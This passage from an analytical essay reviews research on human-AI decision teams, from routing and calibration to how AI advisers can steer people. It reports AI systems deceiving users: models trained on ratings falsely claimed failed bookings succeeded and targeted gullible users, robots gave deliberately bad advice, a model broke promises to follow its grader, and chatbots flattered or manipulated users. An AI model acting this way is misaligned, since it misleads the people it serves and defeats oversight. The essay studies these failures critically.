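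These figures are estimates for one condition at a time, and the researchers did not test the policy on new cases. They also found that radiologists who combined the evidence correctly should read many more cases with AI help, so better training could weaken the argument for routing. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, proposes a compromise in which the AI reads the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure (reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*).

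#### A test of routing

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested routing directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Online participants judged whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true, and could look things up. The AI was GPT-4o with calibrated probabilities and no internet access. In the routed conditions, the AI judged a statement itself if its probability that the statement was true was above about two-thirds or below a little more than one-third.

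| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

The best arrangement beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so people's knowledge was useful. In an earlier round, people were right 62% of the time when the AI's probability was 50%. But once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, not a significant gain. In this task, the team benefited from people's own judgments but hardly at all from their choices about when to rely on the AI.

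The main problem was participants' overconfidence. In the first round, 29% of the statements that they called definitely false were true. The radiologists, by contrast, had trusted their own readings about as much as they should but the AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves.

### What no fixed rule can guarantee

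A simple router might compare the person's confidence with the AI's and follow whichever is higher. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that such a rule can do worse than either the person or the AI alone. They consider yes-or-no cases in which each gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision. A fixed rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate party only if it always follows the same party, except possibly when the other is completely certain.

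Suppose a clinician and an AI assess 34 patients. In each row of this table, the clinician gives the higher figure for half the patients and the AI for the other half.

| Higher figure | Lower figure | Patients | Need a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 20% | 0% | 24 | 0 |

Both parties are calibrated. Each gives five patients a 60% chance of needing a referral, and three of those five need one. Each gives the other fifteen a 20% chance, and three of those fifteen need one. If either party decides alone and refers everyone above 50%, it makes two needless referrals and misses three necessary ones, for five errors. Following whichever party's estimate is further from 50% means referring nobody, which produces six errors. Averaging the two estimates has the same result.

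If the AI is calibrated, about 60% of the patients it rates at 60% need a referral, but the share may be different among those the clinician rates at 20%. With enough past cases that record both figures and the outcome, the clinic could learn that patients with this pair of ratings always need a referral. A rule that refers only those six patients would make no errors here, but it could fail at another clinic where the two ratings relate differently to the outcome.

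The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but a fixed rule can still work well in a particular setting. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a system that averages an AI's probability with a senior clinician's confidence. The AI alone was right 97% of the time, the senior clinicians 96.8% and the combination 98.1%, although these figures may come from partly different sets of images.

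Combining the person's and the AI's judgments can also be more accurate than using either alone if their errors are independent. The theorem applies only to yes-or-no decisions in which all errors count equally. When accuracy is measured by squared error, the average of two probabilities is never less accurate than the worse of the two.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer routers to people. Neither a router that compares only stated confidence nor a clinician who follows whichever party seems surer has a guarantee. Both need to learn where each party does better, the router from data and the clinician from experience. One safe arrangement is to let the AI decide and have the clinician override only obvious mistakes, but the guarantee holds only if she is completely certain. Even calibrated 95% confidence isn't enough, because she may be wrong much more than 5% of the time when the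 AI disagrees with her.

Routing is much easier when the router has information about whether the person or the AI is better placed to act. In Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Who Takes the Lead?*, language models chose at each step whether to move their own figure through a maze or have a person move another figure. Three of the four models involved the person in about 80% of first moves when the person's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise. The players were four of the researchers. The models had the full layout of the maze, whereas a hospital's routing system has no comparable information about what a doctor knows.

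### Reasons to keep the choice

The missing map is the best argument for leaving the choice to people, because they may notice something that the records leave out. Clinical history improved results in the radiology experiment, so such information has value, but radiologists may not know when to prefer it to the AI's prediction.

Conditions may also change after developers have trained the router. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a clinician's review of its advice lowers this to 93%. A faulty software update then reduces the AI's accuracy to 60%, but her review raises this to 80%. The review lowers accuracy by 2 points before the update and raises it by 20 afterward, so it improves average accuracy only if more than one case in 11 comes after such a failure. That is a large share, and a clinic could also protect itself by checking a random sample of the AI's decisions. People may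 not notice the change, either. In Chiang and Yin's experiment, participants relied on a model more when the cases were unlike its training data.

Responsibility is another reason to keep a person in charge. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that physicians with AI should be compared with physicians alone, partly because regulators require human oversight. The average team in both meta-analyses meets that standard. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this comparison makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But a legal duty to keep a person in charge doesn't make that person's decisions more accurate, and patients may still want to know whether the AI would have done better alone.

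People also need to be able to refuse advice that is accurate by the AI's measure but doesn't serve their interests. If an adviser exaggerates to influence the decision, a person can discount its advice. Under automatic routing, nobody reviews the decisions that go to the AI, so someone would have to notice the problem from the results and change the system.

This protection works only if people use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists. The radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it found no clot and 84% of those where it found one. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the AI's detections, and later they rejected fewer. The change could mean that they had learned when the AI was right or that they had stopped checking.

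*Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) reports interviews with clinicians about an AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Some doctors feared they would become lazy and not open the image at all, and others thought junior colleagues might lack the confidence to overrule the AI.

### What changes as the AI improves

The hundred cases show when a person's choice raises accuracy. Let *u* be the number of cases that only the clinician gets right and *v* the number that only the AI gets right. She improves on the AI alone if, when they disagree, she picks the right answer more often than:

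*v* / (*u* + *v*)

In every row of the table below, she gets 80 cases right on her own. The last two columns give the team's score if she picks correctly in 75% and 100% of disagreements, respectively.

| AI alone | *u* | *v* | Share she must exceed | Score at 75% | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 15 | 60% | 88.75 | 95 |
| 85, with more shared errors | 3 | 8 | 73% | 85.25 | 88 |
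| 95 | 3 | 18 | 86% | 92.75 | 98 |
| 99 | 1 | 20 | 95% | 94.75 | 100 |

With the original AI, a clinician who picks correctly 75% of the time adds almost 4 correct decisions. If her errors coincide with the AI's more often, the same skill adds almost nothing, because she has fewer AI errors to catch. With the 99% accurate AI, she loses more than 4 correct decisions, and could add only 1 even if she always picked correctly. The same calculation applies to a router that sometimes gives her cases the AI would have gotten right.

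A sensible person would override a better AI less often, so her choice would gradually lose its value without doing harm. The evidence suggests that people don't adjust enough. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict how the fact-checking task would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if it could search the web:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
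| People decide everything after seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best routing | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements routed to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Leaving every decision to people was slightly better than leaving it to GPT-4o, but it would be 3.4 points worse than leaving it to the newer model. With the newer model, routing would still send people about one statement in seven but would gain only 0.3 points, because people would barely outperform the AI on most of those statements. The researchers assume that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produces it. They also examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so people may have even less to add.

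Checking facts on Wikipedia, however, gives people little private information. A better model can find more of what is written down, but not a heart murmur that nobody recorded. Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Suppose the 99% AI's one error in 100 cases is a missed heart defect, which does as much harm as 20 needless referrals. A clinician who catches it but makes five needless referrals by overriding correct advice lowers accuracy from 99% to 95%, but prevents four times as much harm as she causes.

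## When adapting to a person becomes steering that person

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight. A developer who knows this could compensate by overstating the AI's confidence in its predictions. The diagnoses might improve, but the radiologists would be acting on false information about the AI.

Suppose a clinician has no idea whether a patient needs a referral, so she starts at 50% and moves halfway toward whatever figure the AI reports. The AI's accurate estimate is 70%. If it reports 70%, she ends up at only 60%, but if it reports 90%, she ends up at the accurate 70%. If she refers patients only above 65%, she makes the right decision only when the AI reports the false figure. An AI trained on her final decisions could therefore learn to report 90%.

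### Exaggerated confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, 2022) tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could then move the slider. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI. Depending on the task, the advice was right on 78% to 90% of questions, while people alone were right on 64% to 73%.

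The researchers first collected 7,871 answers from 246 people, who moved the slider only about half the time. They trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice at all, and another to predict how far she would move. They then searched for the way of displaying confidence that would most improve the predicted final answers. If *L* is the log-odds that the advice is right, the formula is:

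displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α*L* + β)))

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the stated confidence unchanged. Raising β to 1 turns 60% into 80% and 80% into 92%. The recommended answer never changes, so wrong advice is also shown with more confidence.

In an experiment with 200 Americans, accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks more with the exaggerated figures than with the original ones. Among 100 British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The advice was more accurate than the participants on every task, so anything that made them follow it more was likely to help. The results don't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad.

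Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, based their correction on prospect theory, which holds that people underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones. Under the version they used, people treat a reported 90% as about 79% and a reported 10% as about 17%. The system therefore reports a more extreme figure so that people perceive the true probability. In experiments on rain forecasts and loans, people's decisions followed the corrected predictions more closely than ordinary calibrated ones, but their stated trust in the model didn't change. People who follow a forecast more closely don't necessarily decide better, since a couple planning an outdoor wedding, for example, may sensibly move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain.

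Exaggerating an AI's confidence can also make its advice less helpful. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time in every condition. Its advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when its average stated confidence was 70%, but by only 7.2 points when it was 80% and 6.5 points when it was 60%. The inflated figures led people to accept more wrong advice. Unlike Vodrahalli and colleagues, the researchers did not fit the distortion to people's behavior, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that exaggeration helps only when people would otherwise rely on the AI too little.

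The best distortion also depends on the goal. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the likelihood that images of white blood cells showed a type that can indicate cancer. They practiced with an AI that was 94% accurate, then judged new images without it. Those who had seen confidence figures that understated the AI's accuracy reduced their own calibration error by about a third. Calibration did not improve among those who had seen well-calibrated figures or only the AI's answers. Classification accuracy rose by about 3 points in every group. Overstating the AI's confidence may therefore improve immediate decisions, while understating it may improve people's later judgment.

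### Altered explanations

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) altered explanations that score how much each feature of a case, such as a person's occupation, counted toward the AI's answer. They trained a neural network on the choices of 272 people on four tasks to predict what someone would decide, given the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation.

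For each new case, the researchers picked the decision they wanted people to make, then started with random scores and adjusted them until the network predicted that decision. The only constraint was that the scores had to add up in favor of the AI's actual recommendation. The method needs no access to the AI, so the explanation contains no information about how the AI reached its answer.

Li and Yin first used the method to make decisions less fair. On the income task, for example, they steered people toward rating men as high earners and women as low earners. On the reoffending task, they steered people toward predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Participants made significantly less fair decisions than people who saw standard explanations on three of the four tasks, by at least one measure, although both groups saw the same AI recommendations.

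They then used the same method to improve accuracy. This time the target was the answer from a statistical method that combines people's independent judgments with the AI's. Accuracy rose significantly on the tasks about incomes, reoffending and biased text, but not on the one about toxic comments, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated both kinds of altered explanation about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the changes. The ratings support this, although asking participants directly whether something seemed wrong would test it better.

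### Recommending the opposite

A planner can also learn to recommend what it doesn't want. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites for threats. At each site the robot recommends whether to wear protective gear, which prevents injury but slows the team down. The person follows the recommendation with probability *t*, her level of trust, and otherwise does the opposite. The chance that she does what the robot wants is therefore:

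if it recommends what it wants: *t*

if it recommends the opposite: 1 − *t*

At 20% trust, honest advice works 20% of the time and opposite advice works 80% of the time. The robot does worst at 50%, where it can't predict her response, and gains by moving her trust in either direction. Trust falls faster than it rises. In the simulation, trust is α/(α + β), where a correct recommendation adds 10 to α and a wrong one adds 20 to β. If both start at 100, one correct recommendation raises trust to 52% and one wrong one lowers it to 45%. Since distrust is as useful to the robot as trust, the robot sometimes benefits from giving bad advice on purpose so that she predictably does the opposite of what it recommends.

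In *ToP-ToM* (2023), Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi found that a robot in a simulated card game learned the same strategy from a reward for team performance alone. They warn that trust will collapse once people discover the trick. However, both studies built contrary behavior into their simulated people. Psychologists have observed such behavior between people, but neither study shows how often people behave this way toward machines.

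#### Removing the incentive

Guo, Shi and Yang first tried paying the robot a bonus for each recommendation that turned out to be correct, with larger bonuses early in the mission. This made honest advice the best policy in most situations, but not at the last site, where little future trust was at stake. If trust started at 67%, the bonus cost the team almost nothing. If it started at 33%, the average mission score fell from −768 to −833. (Scores are negative because they count injuries and lost time.)

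The size of such a bonus is hard to choose, but *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) offers a way to limit how much it reduces task performance. The method gives each level of trust a value, Φ, and adds γΦ(new trust) − Φ(old trust) to the robot's reward in each round, where γ is the discount factor. Over *N* rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᴺΦ(final trust) − Φ(initial trust). The loss in task performance therefore can't exceed γᴺ times the range of Φ. If Φ runs from 0 to 10 and γ is 0.9, the loss over 15 rounds is at most about 2.1.

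The other remedy is to have the robot assume that a distrustful person ignores its advice and uses her own judgment. Advising the opposite of what it wants her to do then gains the robot nothing, so it stops. But if she actually does the opposite of what it advises, this false assumption lowers the average score from −768 to −878 when trust starts at 33%. Even with this assumption, a robot that rated her judgment above its own would benefit from her distrust.

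Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) add in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that this remedy works only if the robot and the person have the same priorities. A robot that gives speed more weight than the person does could still benefit from misleading them. Their system therefore learns how each person weighs safety against time. Twelve engineering students trusted the system most, and agreed with it most often, when it adopted their priorities. The experiment did not test whether the system also became more honest.

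### Agreeing to keep someone's trust

The ensemble proposed by Amin and colleagues includes a model that learns to repeat people's confident judgments, right or wrong, so that they will listen to advice when they are unsure. When this model advises against a referral, a clinician will take the advice as a judgment about the patient, but it is a prediction of what she would say herself.

Vodrahalli and colleagues' data suggest that this can do harm, although it is harmless in Amin and colleagues' calculations, where a confident person ignores the advice anyway. In the data, confident advice that agreed with people's first answers tended to make them more confident, whether or not the answers were correct. A clinician who is wrong may therefore become less likely to order another test, and a colleague who reads in the record that the AI agreed may count that as a second opinion.

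An adviser may be able to keep her trust without endorsing her mistakes by staying silent wherever she is confident. In Amin and colleagues' formula, only disagreement reduces reliance, so silence would not reduce hers. Real people may need to see an adviser agree with them before they trust it, but the formula doesn't include that effect, so it gives no reason to prefer false agreement to silence.

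### Is this manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues describe four criteria that appear in definitions of manipulation, without settling on one definition:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective, so the effect isn't an accident.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her beliefs or behavior.
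- **Harm:** she would have been better off without the influence.

All the cases above involve an incentive, if the term covers the optimization that produced the display as well as the training of the AI itself. All are also covert in one sense. People know that an adviser is trying to inform their decision, but not that it has exaggerated a figure or invented an explanation. The cases differ more on intent and harm:

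| Case | Who plans the influence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated confidence | the developers | false beliefs about the AI, though average accuracy rose |
| Explanations altered for accuracy | the developers | false beliefs about the AI's reasons, though accuracy rose on three tasks |
| Explanations altered for bias | the attacker | less fair decisions |
| Opposite advice | the planner itself | possible loss of trust, though the team gains in the simulation |
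| Echoed judgments | the developers | uncorrected mistakes, though the simulated team gains |

If manipulation depends only on the system's own intent, opposite advice is the clearest case, because the planner calculates how each recommendation will affect the person. The hostile explanations would then be a tool that one person uses to manipulate another. Those explanations did the most obvious damage, so intent is a poor guide to which systems are dangerous.

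Whether steering harms someone depends on what it is compared with. An AI that echoes doctors' judgments may help patients more on average than an ordinary AI, but a patient whose doctor is confidently wrong might have been better off with an AI that objected. Carroll and colleagues also note that even a beneficial nudge may harm people by bypassing their deliberation. If so, steering could be harmful even when it makes decisions more accurate.

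### Do better decisions justify the distortion?

A defender can reply that accurate figures mislead people too. The clinician who saw 70% ended up believing 60%, while the one who saw 90% ended up with the right belief. If a confidence figure is meant to give people accurate beliefs about the case, the 90% display worked better. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare the exaggeration to a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means. But they acknowledge that their AI can mislead users, and say the method isn't ready for practical use.

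Exaggerated confidence figures may stop working as people adapt to them. If the clinician learns that a reported 90% means 70%, she will read it as 70% and end up at 60% again. The developer would then have to exaggerate more, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to adapt. In *Learning to Trust*, people learned through repeated practice to use even inverted confidence figures.

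The distortion is also tuned to an average person. A colleague who takes the AI's figures at face value would have correctly believed 70% but now believes 90%. Nizri and colleagues used a single estimate of how Americans perceive probabilities, and Vodrahalli and colleagues used one formula for everyone. Fitting the distortion to each person would reduce these errors, but it would require a detailed model of how to influence that person.

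Such a model can be used for any goal. Li and Yin switched from biasing people's decisions to improving them by choosing a different target, and participants rated neither kind of explanation significantly lower than the standard ones. Li and Yin therefore argue for protecting records of how people respond to AI. A hospital that permits well-intentioned distortion would also find ill-intentioned distortion harder to detect, because it could no longer treat every mismatch between the display and the AI's real estimate as a fault.

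### Disclosure and consent

According to Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. For example, a student might ask a recommender system to get her more interested in mathematics. By this standard, an AI could adjust its figures to offset a clinician's habit of underweighting them without manipulating her, if she knew about the adjustment and meaningfully agreed to it.

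Whether the adjustment would still work once disclosed depends on why it works. If people misperceive probabilities the way they misperceive an optical illusion, a correction could help even when they know about it. If it works only because they believe a false figure, it stops working when they learn the figure is false. Opposite advice and echoed judgments also stop working once disclosed. For example, a person who knows that an adviser agrees with her to keep her trust learns nothing from its agreement.

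In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. The share who recognized overconfidence rose from 26% to 74%. But participants also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more good advice, even though the answers were as accurate as before. Their final decisions were no better. A voluntary correction might work better, because this experiment combined disclosure with feedback and nobody had distorted the AI's confidence for the participants' benefit.

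Consent also has limits. A doctor can accept a distorted display for herself, but her patients bear the consequences and haven't agreed to it. Carroll and colleagues mention asking people afterward whether they approve of how a system has changed them. But the company asking may have an interest in the answer, and people may misjudge how the system affected them.

The dispute matters less if honest methods work equally well. An AI could report 70% and add that people usually give such figures too little weight. It could also use the multicalibration described earlier, which takes the clinician's own judgment into account. Both methods adapt to her without telling her anything false.

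A useful experiment would compare these honest displays with exaggerated figures, both secret and disclosed, over several weeks of decisions with feedback. It should measure average accuracy, how many people make worse decisions because of each display, and what they believe about the AI's reliability. Afterward, the researchers would explain the distortion and check whether participants still rely on the AI when it is right. There would be no case for distortion if the honest displays produced the same gains as the exaggerated figures. If only the secretly exaggerated figures produced those gains, anyone defending them would have to argue that people are better off not knowing how their adviser works.

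## Whether AI systems in use build up reliance, and what limits it

Oberman proved that an adviser rewarded with approval can gain by making people rely on it more. Whether AI systems in use do this is an empirical question, and the evidence is stronger for some claims than for others. Experiments provide good evidence that training can produce advisers that win approval at the user's expense. There is some evidence that people rely on AI more as they use it, but much weaker evidence that AI systems act in order to increase reliance.

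### Winning approval at the user's expense

Chatbots often let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, which gives developers free training data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on such ratings can do. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and their ratings. In each round, they trained the model toward its best-rated replies and away from its worst-rated ones, then collected ratings for the new version.

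Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks.

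The researchers then changed a simulated therapy chatbot's users so that only 2% of them gave the chatbot good ratings when it encouraged harmful behavior. These users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A tester who read conversations with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from that 2%. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, also failed to distinguish this model from the original.

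Williams and colleagues designed some of their simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 2,405 people in three experiments. Participants either imagined being in a conflict and read an AI-written reply, or discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The AI either took their side or told them they were wrong. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales when the AI took their side.

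| Experiment | Participants | How right they felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People in the live chat also rated the agreeable AI's replies about 9% higher and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgment.

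The comparison group makes these results harder to interpret. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have disliked being condemned as much as they enjoyed being flattered. The researchers had no neutral group, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement. Saying after one conversation that you would use an AI again is also very different from depending on it.

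Ordinary models flattered users without being told to. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. Readers there had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to look for conversations on Claude.ai that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

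But instead of training on raw ratings, many developers use a preference model, an AI that scores replies during training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which replies a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would select. Choosing by its scores did not change the share of bad replies much. At least on these prompts, training with such a model would neither create nor correct an AI's tendency to foster deference.

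#### Following the grader

Longer training may also make a model more likely to follow whoever scores it, against the wishes of its users or developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a single capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

To test honesty, the researchers trained two copies of an early version of the model and two of a late version on invented documents. In each pair, one copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. This contrast matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might infer that everyone else wants the same thing. The researchers then gave the copies a coding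 task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A separate test of coding style covered all four stages. In that test, later versions also sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The rise was small or uncertain on some tasks.

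If the score is based on users' approval, a model like the late version might seek approval even when its developers want candid answers. But Højmark and colleagues didn't test advice or reliance, and safety training could change the result.

### Whether people rely more with use

Some of the clearest figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It long asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files, but users could turn on automatic approval. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's figures from early 2026, automatic approval rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with at least 750. The rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

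Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. But more interruptions don't prove closer attention, because people who approve each action can stop the agent by saying no, and once they turn on automatic approval they have to interrupt it instead.

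The same figures could arise without anyone changing their behavior. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically. If 16 of those 20 keep using the product but only 24 of the other 80 do, the share of users who approve everything automatically rises from 20% to 40%. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's report, notes another possible explanation, that some users were simply adjusting a cautious default setting to suit themselves.

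Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million chatbot conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms they assessed, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some people consulted the AI before almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Among 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence, the researchers estimate that about a quarter involved users whose support from other people had collapsed.

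They classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that potential harms became more common, especially from about June 2025. Conversations shifted toward personal matters, but that can't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. People may have become more willing to confide in AI, or, as models made fewer simple mistakes, people may have rated fewer conversations about such mistakes, leaving a larger share about personal problems.

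Because Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether any individual came to rely on the AI more. Research that follows people over time helps show this but leaves the cause open. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), people who choose to use chatbots more are also more dependent on them, but the evidence doesn't establish that the type of chatbot researchers assigned them caused the dependence. Lonely or distressed people may both use chatbots more and become more dependent on them.

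#### Has the AI earned it?

People may also rely on an AI more because they have learned that it works. Suppose a programmer is willing to stop reviewing an agent's actions once she expects at least 95% of them to be acceptable. She starts with no idea how reliable it is, so she treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* acceptable actions in a row, her estimate should be:

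(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This reaches 95% after 18 actions. She then stops reviewing, although the agent has done nothing to influence her except its job.

Anthropic's figures partly fit this account. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. They didn't jump when new models came out, so people may have been discovering what existing models could do. Anthropic concludes that users give models less freedom than the models can handle. The change was confined to extreme cases, since the typical turn still took about 45 seconds.

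But people can also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Anthropic sees this high rate as a sign that review can become a habit, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it has. If 98 of 100 requested actions are safe, a person who approves 97 may have rejected both dangerous actions and one safe one, or rejected three safe actions and approved both dangerous ones.

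Anthropic also says that auto mode, which spares users these requests, did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. This supports giving the agent more freedom, but the result could be because the agent rarely needed correcting or because people were poor at correcting it. A better test would be to add harmless but clearly wrong actions to the requests and compare how often new and experienced users catch them. If experienced users approve more requests but catch just as many errors, their reliance is well founded, but if they catch fewer, some of it is habit.

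### Whether systems act to make reliance grow

None of these studies shows an AI in use choosing its messages to make people rely on it more later. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues comes closest, because it learned to single out dependent users, but it exploited dependence that was already there. Its conversations lasted only one exchange, so training could not reward it for making anyone more dependent.

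Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behavior than training over one or two steps. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Ten steps may also be too few. In Oberman's numerical example, an adviser gains from building reliance only in sessions of at least 16 rounds.

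The other studies don't show why AI systems act in ways that could build reliance. Cheng and colleagues told their chatbot to take the user's side, so their experiments show how people respond to flattery but not why models flatter. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, people themselves usually asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages. An AI trained to be helpful could supply these without any tendency to seek future reliance.

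Companies' product decisions can also increase reliance, even if the AI itself has no tendency to encourage it. A company that tests two versions of a chatbot and releases the one that brings more people back may select for dependence without noticing. Product settings can have a more direct effect. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, which reduces human review for everyone who doesn't change the setting. This is very different from a chatbot that flatters people into returning, because Anthropic made the change openly and gave evidence that it was safe.

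Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to test the claim directly. One copy of a model would learn that its grader rewards bringing users back, while its developers want users to become more independent. The other would learn the reverse. Both would then advise the same simulated users over many sessions. If the first copy discouraged users from deciding for themselves more often than the second, and the gap widened at later stages of training, that would be evidence that training can teach a model to build reliance when it expects a reward for doing so. Researchers would still need records from real deployments to show that this happens in practice.

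### Safeguards that change the incentive

Caps limit how far reliance can rise, and resets limit how long an adviser can benefit from it. Developers can also change what the adviser is rewarded for, so that it gains less from reliance.

#### Rewarding later outcomes

A developer can delay asking for a rating until it is clear how the advice turned out. The traveler would rate the booking assistant well for its lie only until she found that she had no ticket. If training used the rating she would give at the airport, it would no longer reward the lie.

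In the ratings collected by Sharma and colleagues, the share of thumbs-up was well below average when conversations showed that people had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, often with regret. The share was above average when people had adopted false beliefs, and most of them continued to hold them. This suggests that later ratings would penalize advice that people come to regret, but not mistakes they never discover. To penalize those mistakes, the reward has to depend on something other than the user's opinion, such as a laboratory result.

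The delay before users rate advice also has to be long enough for any harm to appear. When simulated users asked Williams and colleagues' model about trying something harmful, their later ratings depended on how the experience turned out. The researchers had made the experience pleasant in the short term, so the model learned to recommend it. For example, a rating given the next day would not reflect the harm that smoking does over decades.

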